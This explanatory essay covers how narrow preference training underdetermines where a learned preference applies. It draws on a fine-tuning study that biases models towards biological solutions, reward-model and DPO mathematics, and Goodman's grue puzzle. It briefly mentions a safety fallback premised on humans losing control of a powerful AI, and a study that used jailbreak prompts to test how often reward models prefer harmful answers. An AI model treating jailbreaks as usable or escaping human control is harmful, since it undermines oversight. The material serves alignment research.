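# Why narrow preference training leaves the scope of the learned preference open

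## A preference trained in one setting and the question of where it applies

Developers often train AI models to favour one kind of answer or option over another, such as a polite reply over a rude one, or safe code over code with a known security hole. The training examples usually come from a limited range of situations, the *training context*, but the model has to choose in many other situations once people use it. The *scope* of a learned preference is the set of situations in which the preference affects the model's choices. It can be as narrow as the training context or far wider, and examples from one context do not show which.

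### The Bioalignment study

The Bioalignment study of March 2026 is a small case with usable numbers. Its two authors wanted language models to think better of biological solutions to engineering problems, such as search algorithms that imitate ant colonies. To measure what models thought already, they wrote 50 prompts across four domains: materials, energy, manufacturing and algorithms. Each prompt sets out six possible sources of a solution, three biological and three synthetic. The model then places what *A Plan B for AI safety*, an account by one of the authors, calls bets on the six. (The method borrows from the Kelly criterion, a formula that sets the size of a bet by the bettor's estimate of the chance of winning.)

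The score is the model's average stated probability of success for the biological sources minus its average for the synthetic ones. Suppose a model gives the biological sources 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40, and the synthetic ones 0.70, 0.60 and 0.65. The averages are 0.50 and 0.65, so the model scores -0.15 on that prompt. The authors treat any overall score within 0.05 of zero as neutral.

Ten models scored from +0.224 (Claude Opus 4.5) to -0.143 (Gemini 2.0 Flash). The researchers then fine-tuned the two lowest-scoring models with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Here the dataset came from 6,636 open-access papers on biological problem-solving and contained about 22 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama's main result used a quarter of this data,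 and Qwen was trained on only 544 examples.

| Domain | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | -0.172 | -0.010 | -0.153 | -0.088 |
| Energy | -0.158 | -0.030 | -0.101 | -0.055 |
| Manufacturing | -0.121 | +0.005 | -0.091 | -0.042 |
| Materials | -0.114 | -0.003 | -0.105 | -0.042 |
| All 50 prompts | -0.141 | -0.009 | -0.111 | -0.057 |

Both overall shifts were statistically significant, and scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 2.5 points of where they began. The preference shifted in the same direction in all four domains in both models, so the authors conclude that the training generalises across problem types. This is true within a fairly narrow range. All four domains consist of engineering problems, and at least two had direct counterparts in the training papers, which covered biomimetic materials and bioinspired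 algorithms, among other subjects. The table shows the preference spreading evenly within its training context, but provides no evidence about whether it extends to medicine, farming or city planning.

The format of the training data mattered a good deal. The authors presented some of the material as plain text for the model to continue and some as instructions with answers. Llama ended at -0.008 when trained on the full corpus in plain text only, and at +0.102, well outside the neutral band on the biological side, when trained on instruction-formatted data only. The exact size of this gap is uncertain, because the study's default configuration scored +0.082 in one comparison and +0.028 in two others, which suggests that results can differ by about 0.05 for reasons unrelated to the factor under study. Even so, the instruction-only result shows that nothing in the training made the model stop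 at neutral. Llama's near-zero headline score depends partly on the amount and format of the training data.

### Two readings of a score near zero

The prompts were designed to make biological and synthetic solutions equally plausible, so a fair judge should score about zero. Llama scored -0.009 after training, but a model with a standing bias towards biology could produce the same score, so the result doesn't establish that Llama had become a fair judge.

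Suppose, as an invented example, that Llama originally undervalued biological options by 0.13 on evenly matched problems, perhaps because it had seen little about them, but correctly rated the problems on which a synthetic option is plainly better. Fine-tuning could have corrected this in two ways. Llama could have learned to rate biological options more highly on problems that biology handles well. This is a *conditional rule*, a preference that applies only when the situation has some feature. Or Llama could have learned to add 0.13 to its rating of every biological option, whatever the problem. This is an *unconditional bias*, a preference that applies in every situation, also called the context-blind reading of the training data.

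The two versions of Llama give identical answers on evenly matched problems, but they can differ when the synthetic option deserves a lead. If that lead is 0.10, the version with the conditional rule preserves it, while the version with the unconditional bias turns it into a biological lead of 0.03 and recommends the worse solution. A test would need problems of this kind to separate the two readings, and the 50 prompts exclude them by design. The authors list recommending biology where synthetic solutions are clearly superior as a possible unintended effect of their training, but they did not test for it.

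The training data had the same gap as the test. A *contrast example* is a training example from a situation where the usually favoured option is the wrong choice. Here, that would be a case where engineers tried the biological approach and the synthetic one proved better. The corpus deliberately emphasised biological problem-solving, so it would have included such cases only by accident.

A score of zero might not mean that a judge is unbiased, either. The ten models' scores spread around zero, which the authors take as a sign that the prompts were balanced, but the spread shows only that the models disagree. If the synthetic solutions were slightly better on average, a fair judge would score below zero, and Llama's original -0.141 would partly reflect accurate judgement as well as any prejudice.

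### Scope and strength

The *strength* of a learned preference is how large a disadvantage in quality it can outweigh, which is separate from its scope. The invented bonus of 0.13 would overturn a synthetic option's lead of 0.10 but would only cut a lead of 0.40 to 0.27. A weak preference with a wide scope would tip close decisions towards biology in every field but never change a clear one. A strong preference with a narrow scope might lead a model to recommend a hopeless biological adhesive to a materials engineer, yet have no effect outside engineering.

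Testers can easily mistake a weak preference for an absent one. If the fine-tuned model chooses correctly on a few medical questions where one answer is clearly better, the preference may be absent from medicine, or present but too weak to change the choice. Averages can lead to the reverse mistake, where a preference that is absent on some prompts looks like a weak preference on all of them. An average shift of 0.13 could come from a bonus of 0.13 on every prompt, or from a bonus of 0.26 on half of them and none on the rest.

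This difference may be visible in the study's figures on variation for models that the authors did not train. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both favoured biology on average, by 0.224 and 0.164 respectively. Claude's score barely changed from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.055, while Gemini's varied more widely, at 0.166. Claude's pattern is roughly what a constant bonus would produce, while Gemini's looks more like case-by-case judgement, or noise. The comparison is weak because the authors used Claude Opus 4.5 to help write the prompts, which they warn may have raised its score.

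### What the trainers wanted

Whether a wide scope counts as a fault depends on the *intended value*, the wider aim, if any, for which the trainers rewarded the favoured option. In this case they had such an aim. *A Plan B for AI safety* presents the training as a fallback in case humans fail to control a powerful AI system. It argues that if such a system had learned that biology is a rich source of solutions, it would have a reason of its own to preserve living things. The author calls this a "soft constraint" and concedes the risk that the system might become keener to use and study living things for its own ends.

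This aim requires a wide scope, because a preference that operated only when an engineer asked about adhesives would not protect ecosystems. The authors also regard a bias towards biology in the wrong engineering problems as a harm. They therefore need a high regard for biology to apply well beyond the training context, but the habit of recommending biological solutions to apply only where the evidence supports it. The training examples do not distinguish between the two.

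The published descriptions of the model leave the scope of the preference just as open. In the model card for *Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct-Bioaligned*, Bioaligned Labs says the fine-tuning is meant to increase the model's preference for biological sources, but recommends the model for uses that need "balanced consideration" of biological and synthetic solutions. On GitHub, it describes the accompanying code as a way to reduce anti-biological bias. A model could satisfy all three descriptions on the 50 prompts, but on a problem where the synthetic solution is clearly better, a model with an increased preference for biological sources and a balanced model would respond differently.

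### How much weight the case can bear

The study is better as an illustration than as evidence about AI models in general. Both fine-tuned models have about 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the authors don't claim that larger models would respond the same way. Bioaligned Labs, a nonprofit founded by one of the authors, funded the work.

The reported shifts are also measured only against the same model before fine-tuning, so part of the change could come from fine-tuning on any narrow body of text. *Assert, don't describe*, a post about fine-tuning on passages about animal welfare, describes a Llama model that mostly ended up less favourable to animals than it began, even after training on passages in their favour. The suggested explanation is that a hundred short passages on one topic displaced a richer signal from the model's original training. Training a comparison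 model on the same quantity of ordinary engineering papers would show how much of the Bioalignment shift came from the biology.

The benchmark's largest limitation is that it records stated probabilities, not recommendations. The definition of scope concerns what a model chooses, and the study acknowledges that how the probabilities relate to actual decisions is unknown. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies a distinction from economics to this problem. Stated preferences are the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences are the patterns in its decisions in concrete scenarios. The bets in the Bioalignment prompts have no consequences, though they are more concrete than a statement of principle.

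Recent work suggests that a model's stated preferences can be very orderly and still not match its behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking of outcomes to the stated choices of seven models in each of four domains. The rankings predicted further stated choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, but the paper's subtitle describes its overall finding as a "utility-behavior gap". *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to predict how they would play the final round of several games, where a player has no later moves to plan for. The predictions still differed from the observed play, most consistently on how much money the model secured for itself.

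Small models may be worse in this respect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that weaker models changed their decisions when the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. It also found that stated probabilities are a useful guide to the direction of a model's beliefs, which gives some support to the view that the Bioalignment shift is real.

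*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to check whether a model acts on the probabilities it states. The researchers record the model's stated probability, its action and the true answer, which the model has not seen. If the actions track the truth more closely than the stated probabilities can explain, the model is not acting on the beliefs it states. Similarly, a fine-tuned Llama that states equal odds for biology and synthetics might still recommend biology nearly every time.

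*A Plan B for AI safety* also reports that the authors first asked models directly about their attitudes to biology, but turned to bets because some models gave "canned" responses as soon as they recognised a question about green ethics. On this account, some earlier training had given those models a conditional rule, under which their answers depended on the type of question. Narrow scope does occur, then, and it sometimes interferes with measurement.

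### Preference pairs and reward models

The Bioalignment models learned from text alone, but developers more often instil preferences through comparisons between responses. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training on example answers adjusts the model one token at a time towards a specific text. Preference training works on whole responses and teaches the model which response is better and which kinds to avoid. The training data consists of *preference pairs*, each containing two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one.

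Developers commonly use such pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. In the standard set-up, which *WorldPM* (2025) describes, the reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*. The difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

P(y₀ preferred to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁)))

When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. In a second stage, described in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), developers use the reward model to adjust a language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring answers less likely.

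The Bioalignment problem applies unchanged to this method. A dataset might contain a thousand engineering prompts, each with a sound biological answer and an equally sound synthetic one, and people might pick the biological answer every time. A reward model that adds two points to every biological answer would give each label a probability of 88%. A reward model that adds the two points only when the prompt concerns an engineering problem that biology handles well would give the same probabilities. The two models fit these data equally well, so the data provide no reason to prefer either one. They would score answers to other prompts very differently, though, and a language model trained on those scores could learn either the broad preference or the narrow one, depending on which reward model was used.

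This is called *underdetermination*, where several rules fit the data equally well but disagree on new cases. A trained model's preference still ends up with some scope. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it settle on one of the rules that fit its data, and researchers hold four main views about what matters most.

The most cautious view is that examples from a single context cannot determine how widely a preference applies, so any confident prediction rests on an assumption about the learner or on data from other contexts. Others expect a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to learn rules that are simpler by some stated measure, which would favour "choose biology" over "choose biology when the problem suits it". A third group holds that the model treats its training examples as evidence about the person or value behind them, and extends the preference as far as that person would or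 that value implies. A fourth group holds that the preference weakens as situations become less similar, in the model's representation, to the training examples.

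## The view that the training data cannot settle the scope

The argument for the most cautious of the four views is mathematical and fairly short, and it applies to the strength of a preference as well as its scope.

### A model of a learned preference

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way of training on preference pairs, shortens the standard formula for them to σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). A learned preference adds something to the difference, and the addition can have two parts:

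P(favoured option chosen) = σ(q + b + c·k)

The favoured option's advantage in quality is q, which is negative when the option is worse. The unconditional bias b applies everywhere. The conditional bias c applies only in the training context, where k is 1, and k is 0 elsewhere. In the Bioalignment case, q would be how much better the biological solution really is, and k would be 1 for engineering problems.

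If every training example has k = 1, then b and c affect the data only through their sum. Suppose the data show that b + c = 2. All the models in the following table then fit the data equally well. The percentages are how often each model chooses the favoured option when the two options are equally good.

| b | c | Inside the training context | Outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
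| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 50% |
| -1 | 3 | 88% | 27% |

The model in the last row avoids the favoured option everywhere except in the training context. The training examples are consistent with this behaviour, though it may seem a perverse thing to learn from data in which that option is always preferred.

Examples with k = 0 would separate the rows, because c drops out and only b remains. If the trainers instead add difficult examples from inside the training context, such as engineering problems on which the biological solution is clearly worse, and label them accordingly, q falls below zero but k is still 1. Those examples limit the sum b + c, and so the strength of the preference, without affecting how it is divided between b and c. A developer who collected contrast examples only from engineering could therefore end up with a weaker preference whose scope is still unknown.

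A single k is also a simplification. The Bioalignment training examples shared many features besides their subject, including their language and academic style. Each shared feature could be the condition in a different conditional rule, so many more rules fit the data than the table shows.

### Why more examples of the same kind do not help

Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of belief. After some data arrive, the odds on one hypothesis over a second equal the earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second.

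Suppose a learner begins with odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the unconditional reading (b = 4.4, c = 0) over the conditional reading (b = 0, c = 4.4). Both readings give every in-context label the same probability, so each example has a likelihood ratio of 1. After a thousand examples, the odds are still 20 to 1.

A contrast example added from outside the training context might show the favoured option losing when it is worse by 2.2. The conditional reading gives this outcome a probability of σ(2.2), or 90%. The unconditional reading gives it only 10%, because the bias of 4.4 outweighs the gap in quality. The example therefore favours the conditional reading by 9 to 1. Two such examples favour it by 81 to 1, so odds of 20 to 1 for the unconditional reading become 20 to 81, or about 4 to 1 against it. A learner that began at 1,000 to 1 would need only four examples to favour the conditional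 reading.

Multiplying the ratios like this assumes the examples are independent, but two rewordings of one medical question provide little more evidence than the question itself. The calculation also leaves out the trainer's choice of prompts, which may be evidence of how widely the trainer meant the preference to apply.

Statisticians have a general version of this result. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) considers models in which the data bear directly on some unknown quantities but not on others. Once someone knows the first set of quantities, the data add nothing to their prior knowledge of the rest. Here a learner can infer b + c from the data, and once it knows that sum, further examples from the same context do not change its beliefs about b.

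Training can still change the learner's beliefs about b. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, show that under some priors, data can inform a learner about a quantity that the data alone could not identify. Suppose the learner initially expects b and c to be around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. After learning that b + c = 2, it will expect b to be 1, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.71. If it had started with a standard deviation of 3 for b, it would expect b to be 1.8. The data changed the estimate in both cases, but the prior determined how the sum was divided between b and c. Further in-context examples will not reduce the uncertainty that remains.

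### Strength is open too

One-sided data can also leave the size of the sum b + c open. Suppose every training pair contains two equally good answers (q = 0), and the labellers always pick the favoured one. The usual training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the labels, is then −log σ(b + c) for each pair, and it keeps falling as the sum grows.

| Total bias (b + c) | Loss per equal pair | Favoured option chosen when equal | Favoured option chosen when worse by 3 |
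|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 73% | 12% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 98% | 73% |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 99.97% | 99% |

A model with a bias of 1 and a model with a bias of 4 behave fairly similarly on equal pairs, where both usually choose the favoured option. On a pair with a quality gap of -3, the model with a bias of 1 picks the worse answer 12% of the time, while the model with a bias of 4 picks it 73% of the time. The training data contain no pairs of this kind, so the final strength of the bias depends on when the developer stops training and on any penalty for moving too far from the original model.

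Such a penalty may help less than expected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method from the 2023 paper, trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, and has a setting, β, meant to keep the trained model close to the original. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that when the labels always favour the same option, the score difference implied by DPO tends to infinity whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) summarises a similar concern, raised earlier by Azar and colleagues, that without a separate reward model DPO may drift towards choosing the same option every time. These results describe where training leads if it continues long enough, and a short fine-tuning run stops well before that.

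Other methods do produce a definite strength, but they don't get it from one-sided labels. Azar and colleagues proposed a squared loss that, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) explains, sets the same target lead of 1/2 for every pair. The method's designers chose this target, not the labellers. In the choice model above, equal pairs would then give b + c = 0.5, and the model would pick an answer that is worse by 3 about 8% of the time.

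*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) uses ratings of how much better one answer is than the other, and sets a higher target when the gap is larger. Two answers with equal ratings get a target of 50%, which removes the reason for a bias to grow. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to data in which labellers can declare a tie. Both require the developer to record more than which answer won.

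Disagreement among labellers can also show how strong a preference is. If they pick the favoured answer in 88% of pairs that are otherwise equal, the best fit is a bias of 2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general form of this result. Perfectly consistent comparisons reveal only the order of the options, while comparisons with the right kind of random error also reveal the distances between them. A developer who removes every disputed label to clean up a dataset may discard the only evidence about how strong the preference should be.

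### Emeralds, epidemics and rewards

The philosopher Nelson Goodman published the best-known version of the underlying puzzle in 1955. He called an object *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that every green emerald examined so far is also grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although they conflict about any emerald first examined after that time.

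Goodman answered the natural objection that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition includes a date. He defined *bleen* as the reverse of grue, meaning blue before the date and green after it. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, "green" would be the artificial word, since it would mean grue before the date and bleen after it.

Which of two learned preferences is simpler also depends on the learner's concepts, and the examples don't determine those. "Choose biology" seems to be a plain rule, and "choose biology for engineering problems and synthetics for everything else" seems to have a condition attached. This would be reversed for a learner with a basic concept, "fitting", that covered biological answers to engineering questions and synthetic answers to all others. The second rule would then be "choose the fitting option", and the first would need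 to mention the context.

Goodman thought that people expect emeralds to be green because they have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue". He called this property of "green" entrenchment. His explanation depends on the learner's history, not on the emeralds. A pretrained language model also has a history, which is a plausible source of the prior odds in the Bayesian calculation.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar problem in machine learning practice. It calls a training process underspecified if the process could produce many models that do equally well on test data from the training setting. One of its examples has almost the same algebra as the choice model. In a standard epidemic model, early case counts determine only the early growth rate, β − 1/D, where β here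 is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious.

In an invented example, a disease with β = 0.8 and D = 2 days grows at a rate of 0.3 a day, and so does one with β = 0.35 and D = 20 days. But about 8% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 58% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D at which the fitting procedure started.

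They found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from genes, using different but closely correlated genetic markers. The models performed similarly on British participants in a large health study but varied much more on the other participants. A model's performance on one group was a poor guide to its performance on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.135. They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements such as the starting weights. All reached about 75.9% accuracy on the usual test. In every application they studied, models that were equivalent on the usual test differed on tests of their behaviour in other conditions.

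These experiments support the view most directly, because the training data stayed the same while the behaviour changed. But they are old and used models that predict facts or label images. They show that underdetermination can have practical effects, but they do not measure how much the scope of a preference varies between two fine-tuned copies of a modern language model.

Skalse and colleagues provide the closest formal counterpart for preferences. They consider an agent that moves through a series of states and collects rewards, and ask what someone could learn about the rewards by comparing complete paths. They write that if two reward functions produce the same preferences, "no amount of preference data can distinguish them". Even unlimited comparisons place no constraint on the reward for any step that the agent could not reach in the training environment. They also cannot rule out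 some changes to the reward that leave the best behaviour the same.

If a learned reward is used in a new environment where the reachable states are very different, there are no guarantees, and the outcome depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias. Under some assumptions, the same can happen when the new environment has the same states but the agent's actions have different consequences. This second result is less general than the first because it depends on rewards being sensitive to where an action leads.

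*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a concrete example. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the comparisons between short clips of behaviour, because the constant cancels out, but it can change what the agent should do in a task that ends on success. A small bonus for each step may encourage the agent to delay finishing, and a small penalty may encourage it to hurry.

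This kind of ambiguity is a problem only in some applications. Skalse and colleagues call an application tolerant of it if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result there. Using a Bioaligned model only to answer engineering questions would be such an application, since all four rows of the first table match on those questions. The ambiguity matters because developers usually release models for much wider use.

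Training a language model on a reward does not remove the ambiguity. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* implies that the ideal trained model multiplies the original probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x* by a factor that depends on the reward:

new probability of *y* given *x* ∝ original probability × e^(r(x, y)/β)

This formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, so fine-tuning can be read as conditioning the model on a statement, roughly "answers with a high reward are more likely". When the reward comes from one-sided comparisons, the statement could mean that biological answers are better in general, or only that they are better for engineering problems like those compared. The formula needs a reward for every prompt, including medical and legal ones, but the comparisons supply it only for engineering.

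### How much the argument proves

The argument shows that something other than the in-context examples decides the scope, but it gives no reason to prefer either reading. The odds of 20 to 1 were an assumption, and the mathematics applies equally to a learner that starts at 1 to 20. The other three views are possible explanations of the prior odds, so a person could accept the whole argument and hold any of them.

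Underdetermination also does not make a model's behaviour unpredictable. Nearly everyone expects the next emerald to be green. If a developer had fine-tuned fifty models on one-sided data and found a wide scope every time, they could reasonably expect a wide scope from the next model. The cautious view allows this prediction because it relies on evidence about how such models learn, and rules out only inferring the scope from the training examples alone.

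How much the view matters in practice therefore depends on how much learners differ. Recent work on reward models suggests that the starting model matters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama versions began with a bias towards words about agency, such as personal achievement, and the Gemma versions towards words about communion, or connection with others. The difference shrank during preference training, and shrank more with more data, but the base model could still have a substantial effect after training on a very large amount of data. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models also slightly favour text written by the language model they were built on.

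In the choice model, an inherited bias should shrink where the training comparisons bear on it and persist where they don't. The fading of the Llama and Gemma biases fits the first half of that prediction. More data would not necessarily correct a preference's scope, however, because a thousand further engineering examples would not provide the relevant comparisons. The study covered only two base models and two kinds of value, so the typical size of the effect is still unclear.

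### Are real datasets ever one-sided?

One objection is that real datasets differ from the one the argument describes. A corpus of thousands of examples will include some from outside the intended context and a few in which the favoured option loses. By the Bayesian calculation, two good contrast examples are enough to overturn odds of 20 to 1, so accidental ones might settle the scope without anyone planning it.

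This is correct in principle, so underdetermination is a matter of degree in most real cases. But stray examples are likely to be weaker evidence than the two in the calculation. A learner that expects one label in ten to be a mistake can't get a likelihood ratio above 9 from any single label. If it expects three mistakes in ten, the limit is about 2.3, and it would need at least four contrast examples to overturn the same odds. In some stray examples, the favoured option will also win outside the training context on its merits, and a learner that can't judge quality accurately may take this as evidence of a general bias.

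Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give another reason why a few strays may not be enough. They use singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how an ideal Bayesian learner would choose among the solutions available to a neural network. After *n* examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a simple solution over a complex one is roughly:

(complexity gap) × log n − (extra loss of the simple solution) × n

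Suppose the unconditional reading is simpler, with a complexity gap of 5, and one training example in a thousand is a contrast example with a likelihood ratio of 9. Each contrast example adds about 2.2 to the unconditional reading's loss, or 0.0022 averaged over the dataset. After 1,000 examples the formula gives 34.5 − 2.2 ≈ 32, which is overwhelming support for the reading that fits the data worse. The formula favors the other reading only after about 23,000 examples, of which 23 are contrast examples. These numbers are invented, and the switch would happen sooner with a smaller complexity gap.

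The formula also limits the earlier claim that in-context examples leave the odds unchanged, which holds only for two fixed rules. A network can usually implement each rule through many combinations of weights, and as data accumulate, the odds shift towards the rule that needs less precise settings, even if both fit perfectly. This shift comes from how the network represents the rules, since the labels still don't favour either one. All of this applies to an ideal Bayesian learner. The authors hypothesise that gradient descent, the procedure developers use, resembles such a learner. The simplicity view is mainly concerned with what gradient descent does with b and c.

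A flexible model can also treat contrast examples as exceptions. If they all concern adhesives, the rule "choose biology, except for adhesives" fits them perfectly but still leaves open how the model will choose in medicine and law. This is a smaller version of Goodman's problem. Experiments are needed to find out how far a model generalizes from a contrast example.

### Contexts that the model cannot see

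Even a balanced dataset can fail to settle the scope if the model's input leaves out the feature that matters. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call information *hidden context* when it affects people's labels but is not in the model's input. It might be the labeller's income, the instructions the labeller received, or the purpose of the task.

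Suppose labellers prefer biological solutions only for engineering clients, with b = 0 and c = 2, and half of the pairs come from such clients. The options are equally good, and the prompts don't mention the client. The labellers pick biology 88% of the time for engineers and 50% of the time for everyone else, or 69% overall. A reward model with no information about the client will fit the overall rate with an unconditional bias of 0.8. The labellers followed a conditional rule and the data covered both contexts, but the model still learns to favour biology for all clients.

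Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, the average benefit is 1.2 points, but the information loses four comparisons out of five, so preference learning would rank it below the alternative. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

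They tested the effect on a dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The data given to the reward models did not show which standard applied to each pair. They then used *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model, and counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one.

| Training data | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
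|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model learned a compromise between the two standards. It preferred the harmful answer about seven times as often as the model trained on harmlessness alone, even though half of its data came from the same source as that model's. Training on harmlessness alone does not solve the problem, because that model's accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance.

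The proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, where a wide range indicates a possible hidden context. Using the low end of the range reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. However, this method makes the model more careful only where the labels conflict. If all the labels came from one context and agreed, the range would be narrow even if the scope of the preference were completely open.

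## The view that learners favour the simpler, context-blind rule

Unlike the cautious view, the simplicity view predicts the scope of the learned preference. It holds that a learner trained on examples where the favoured option always wins will usually learn to favour that option everywhere, because the unconditional bias is the simpler rule. The rule "choose biology" requires a way to recognise biological answers and a push towards them. "Choose biology for engineering problems" requires both of these, plus a way to recognise engineering problems and a link between that recognition and the push.

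Linking the preference to the prompt's subject makes the rule harder to learn. Both answers in a preference pair reply to the same prompt, so its subject alone can't explain why one of them won. A rule limited to engineering prompts has to rely on the combination of an engineering prompt and a biological answer, and a learner may first have to build a signal for that combination.

A conditional rule also fits the training data less well than an unconditional one if its detector misses some engineering prompts. Suppose each rule applies a bias of 4. When the two answers are equally good, the conditional rule gives the training label a probability of 98% if the detector fires and 50% if it doesn't, while the unconditional rule gives 98% every time. Each missed prompt therefore favours the unconditional rule by about 2 to 1, and ten of them favour it by about 850 to 1.

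This part of the argument is weak where the context is easy to recognise, since a modern language model will rarely mistake an engineering question for a medical one. It is stronger where the category is hard to apply, as even engineers might find with "problems that biology handles well". A model could easily learn to favour biology for all engineering problems when the trainers meant only the suitable ones.

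### A derivation with two weights

The choice model can show how far this tendency should go. Let the model's internal signal for the training context have size s in every training example and 0 everywhere else:

P(favoured option chosen) = σ(q + b + c·s)

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to its effect on the loss. For two equally good answers the loss is −log σ(b + c·s), so each step changes the weights as follows:

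change in b ∝ 1 − σ(b + c·s)

change in c ∝ s × (1 − σ(b + c·s))

The two lines differ only by the factor s, so c always moves s times as far as b. If both start at zero, c equals s·b throughout training. Suppose training stops when the total preference, b + c·s, reaches m. Substituting s·b for c gives b(1 + s²) = m, and therefore:

b = m / (1 + s²)

The table shows the result for m = 4. Inside the training context, all three models choose the favoured option 98% of the time when the options are equally good.

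| Size of context signal (s) | b | c | Favoured option chosen outside the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.67 | 1.10 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 60% |

Nearly all of the preference ends up in the unconditional bias b when the context signal is faint, but most of it stays tied to the context when the signal is strong. The tendency to learn the context-blind rule therefore depends on how strongly the model represents the context and isn't a fixed property of gradient descent. If the model has to build the combined signal during training, the signal's strength s starts near zero and early learning goes almost entirely into b.

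The same values of b and c also have the smallest b² + c² of any pair that gives the total m, so the derivation describes a preference for small weights as well as a path taken by training. The two stay connected in longer training. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a known result that, in linear models of this type, gradient descent tends towards the direction with the smallest sum of squares when some setting of the weights gets every label right.

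They contrast this with Adam, a popular optimiser (the procedure that turns slopes into weight changes). Adam rescales the step for each weight, and in its simplest version b and c move equally far whatever s is. That gives b = m/(1 + s), and the model chooses the favoured option outside the context 96%, 88% and 73% of the time for the same three signal sizes. The preference therefore has a wider scope under Adam than under gradient descent when the context signal is strong, and a slightly narrower one when it is faint.

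Several other assumptions affect the numbers:

- **Equal learning rates.** If c learned ten times as fast as b, a signal of size 1 would give b = 0.36, and the favoured option would win 59% of the time outside the context instead of 88%.
- **One context signal.** Nine separate signals of size 1, perhaps for vocabulary, format and subject, have the same effect as one signal of size 3. Real training examples share many features, which should narrow the scope.
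- **A signal of zero outside the context.** If the model represented engineering as +1 and everything else as −1, b and c would both be 2 and would cancel outside engineering, leaving no preference there at all.
- **A linear model with fixed signals.** Fine-tuning a language model changes its internal signals as well as the weight it puts on them.

The third of these poses the biggest problem for the simplicity view, because the result depends on a detail of the model's representation that isn't apparent from the training data.

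### What "simple" means

People who hold the simplicity view mean different things by the word, and the biological example shows how much depends on the choice.

| Meaning of "simple" | Simpler rule in the biological example |
|---|---|
| Short description | Unconditional, because it has no condition to state |
| Small weights | Unconditional if s is below 1, conditional if s is above 1 |
| Fast learning | Whichever rule uses the stronger signal |
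| Features that are easy to extract | Unconditional, unless the model already has a signal for the context |
| Frequency in pretraining | Whichever pattern was more common in the original text |

The row for small weights compares the two pure rules. An unconditional bias of 4 needs a weight of 4, while a purely conditional preference of the same total needs a weight of 4/s. At s = 3 that is 1.33, so the conditional rule has the smaller weight even though its description is longer.

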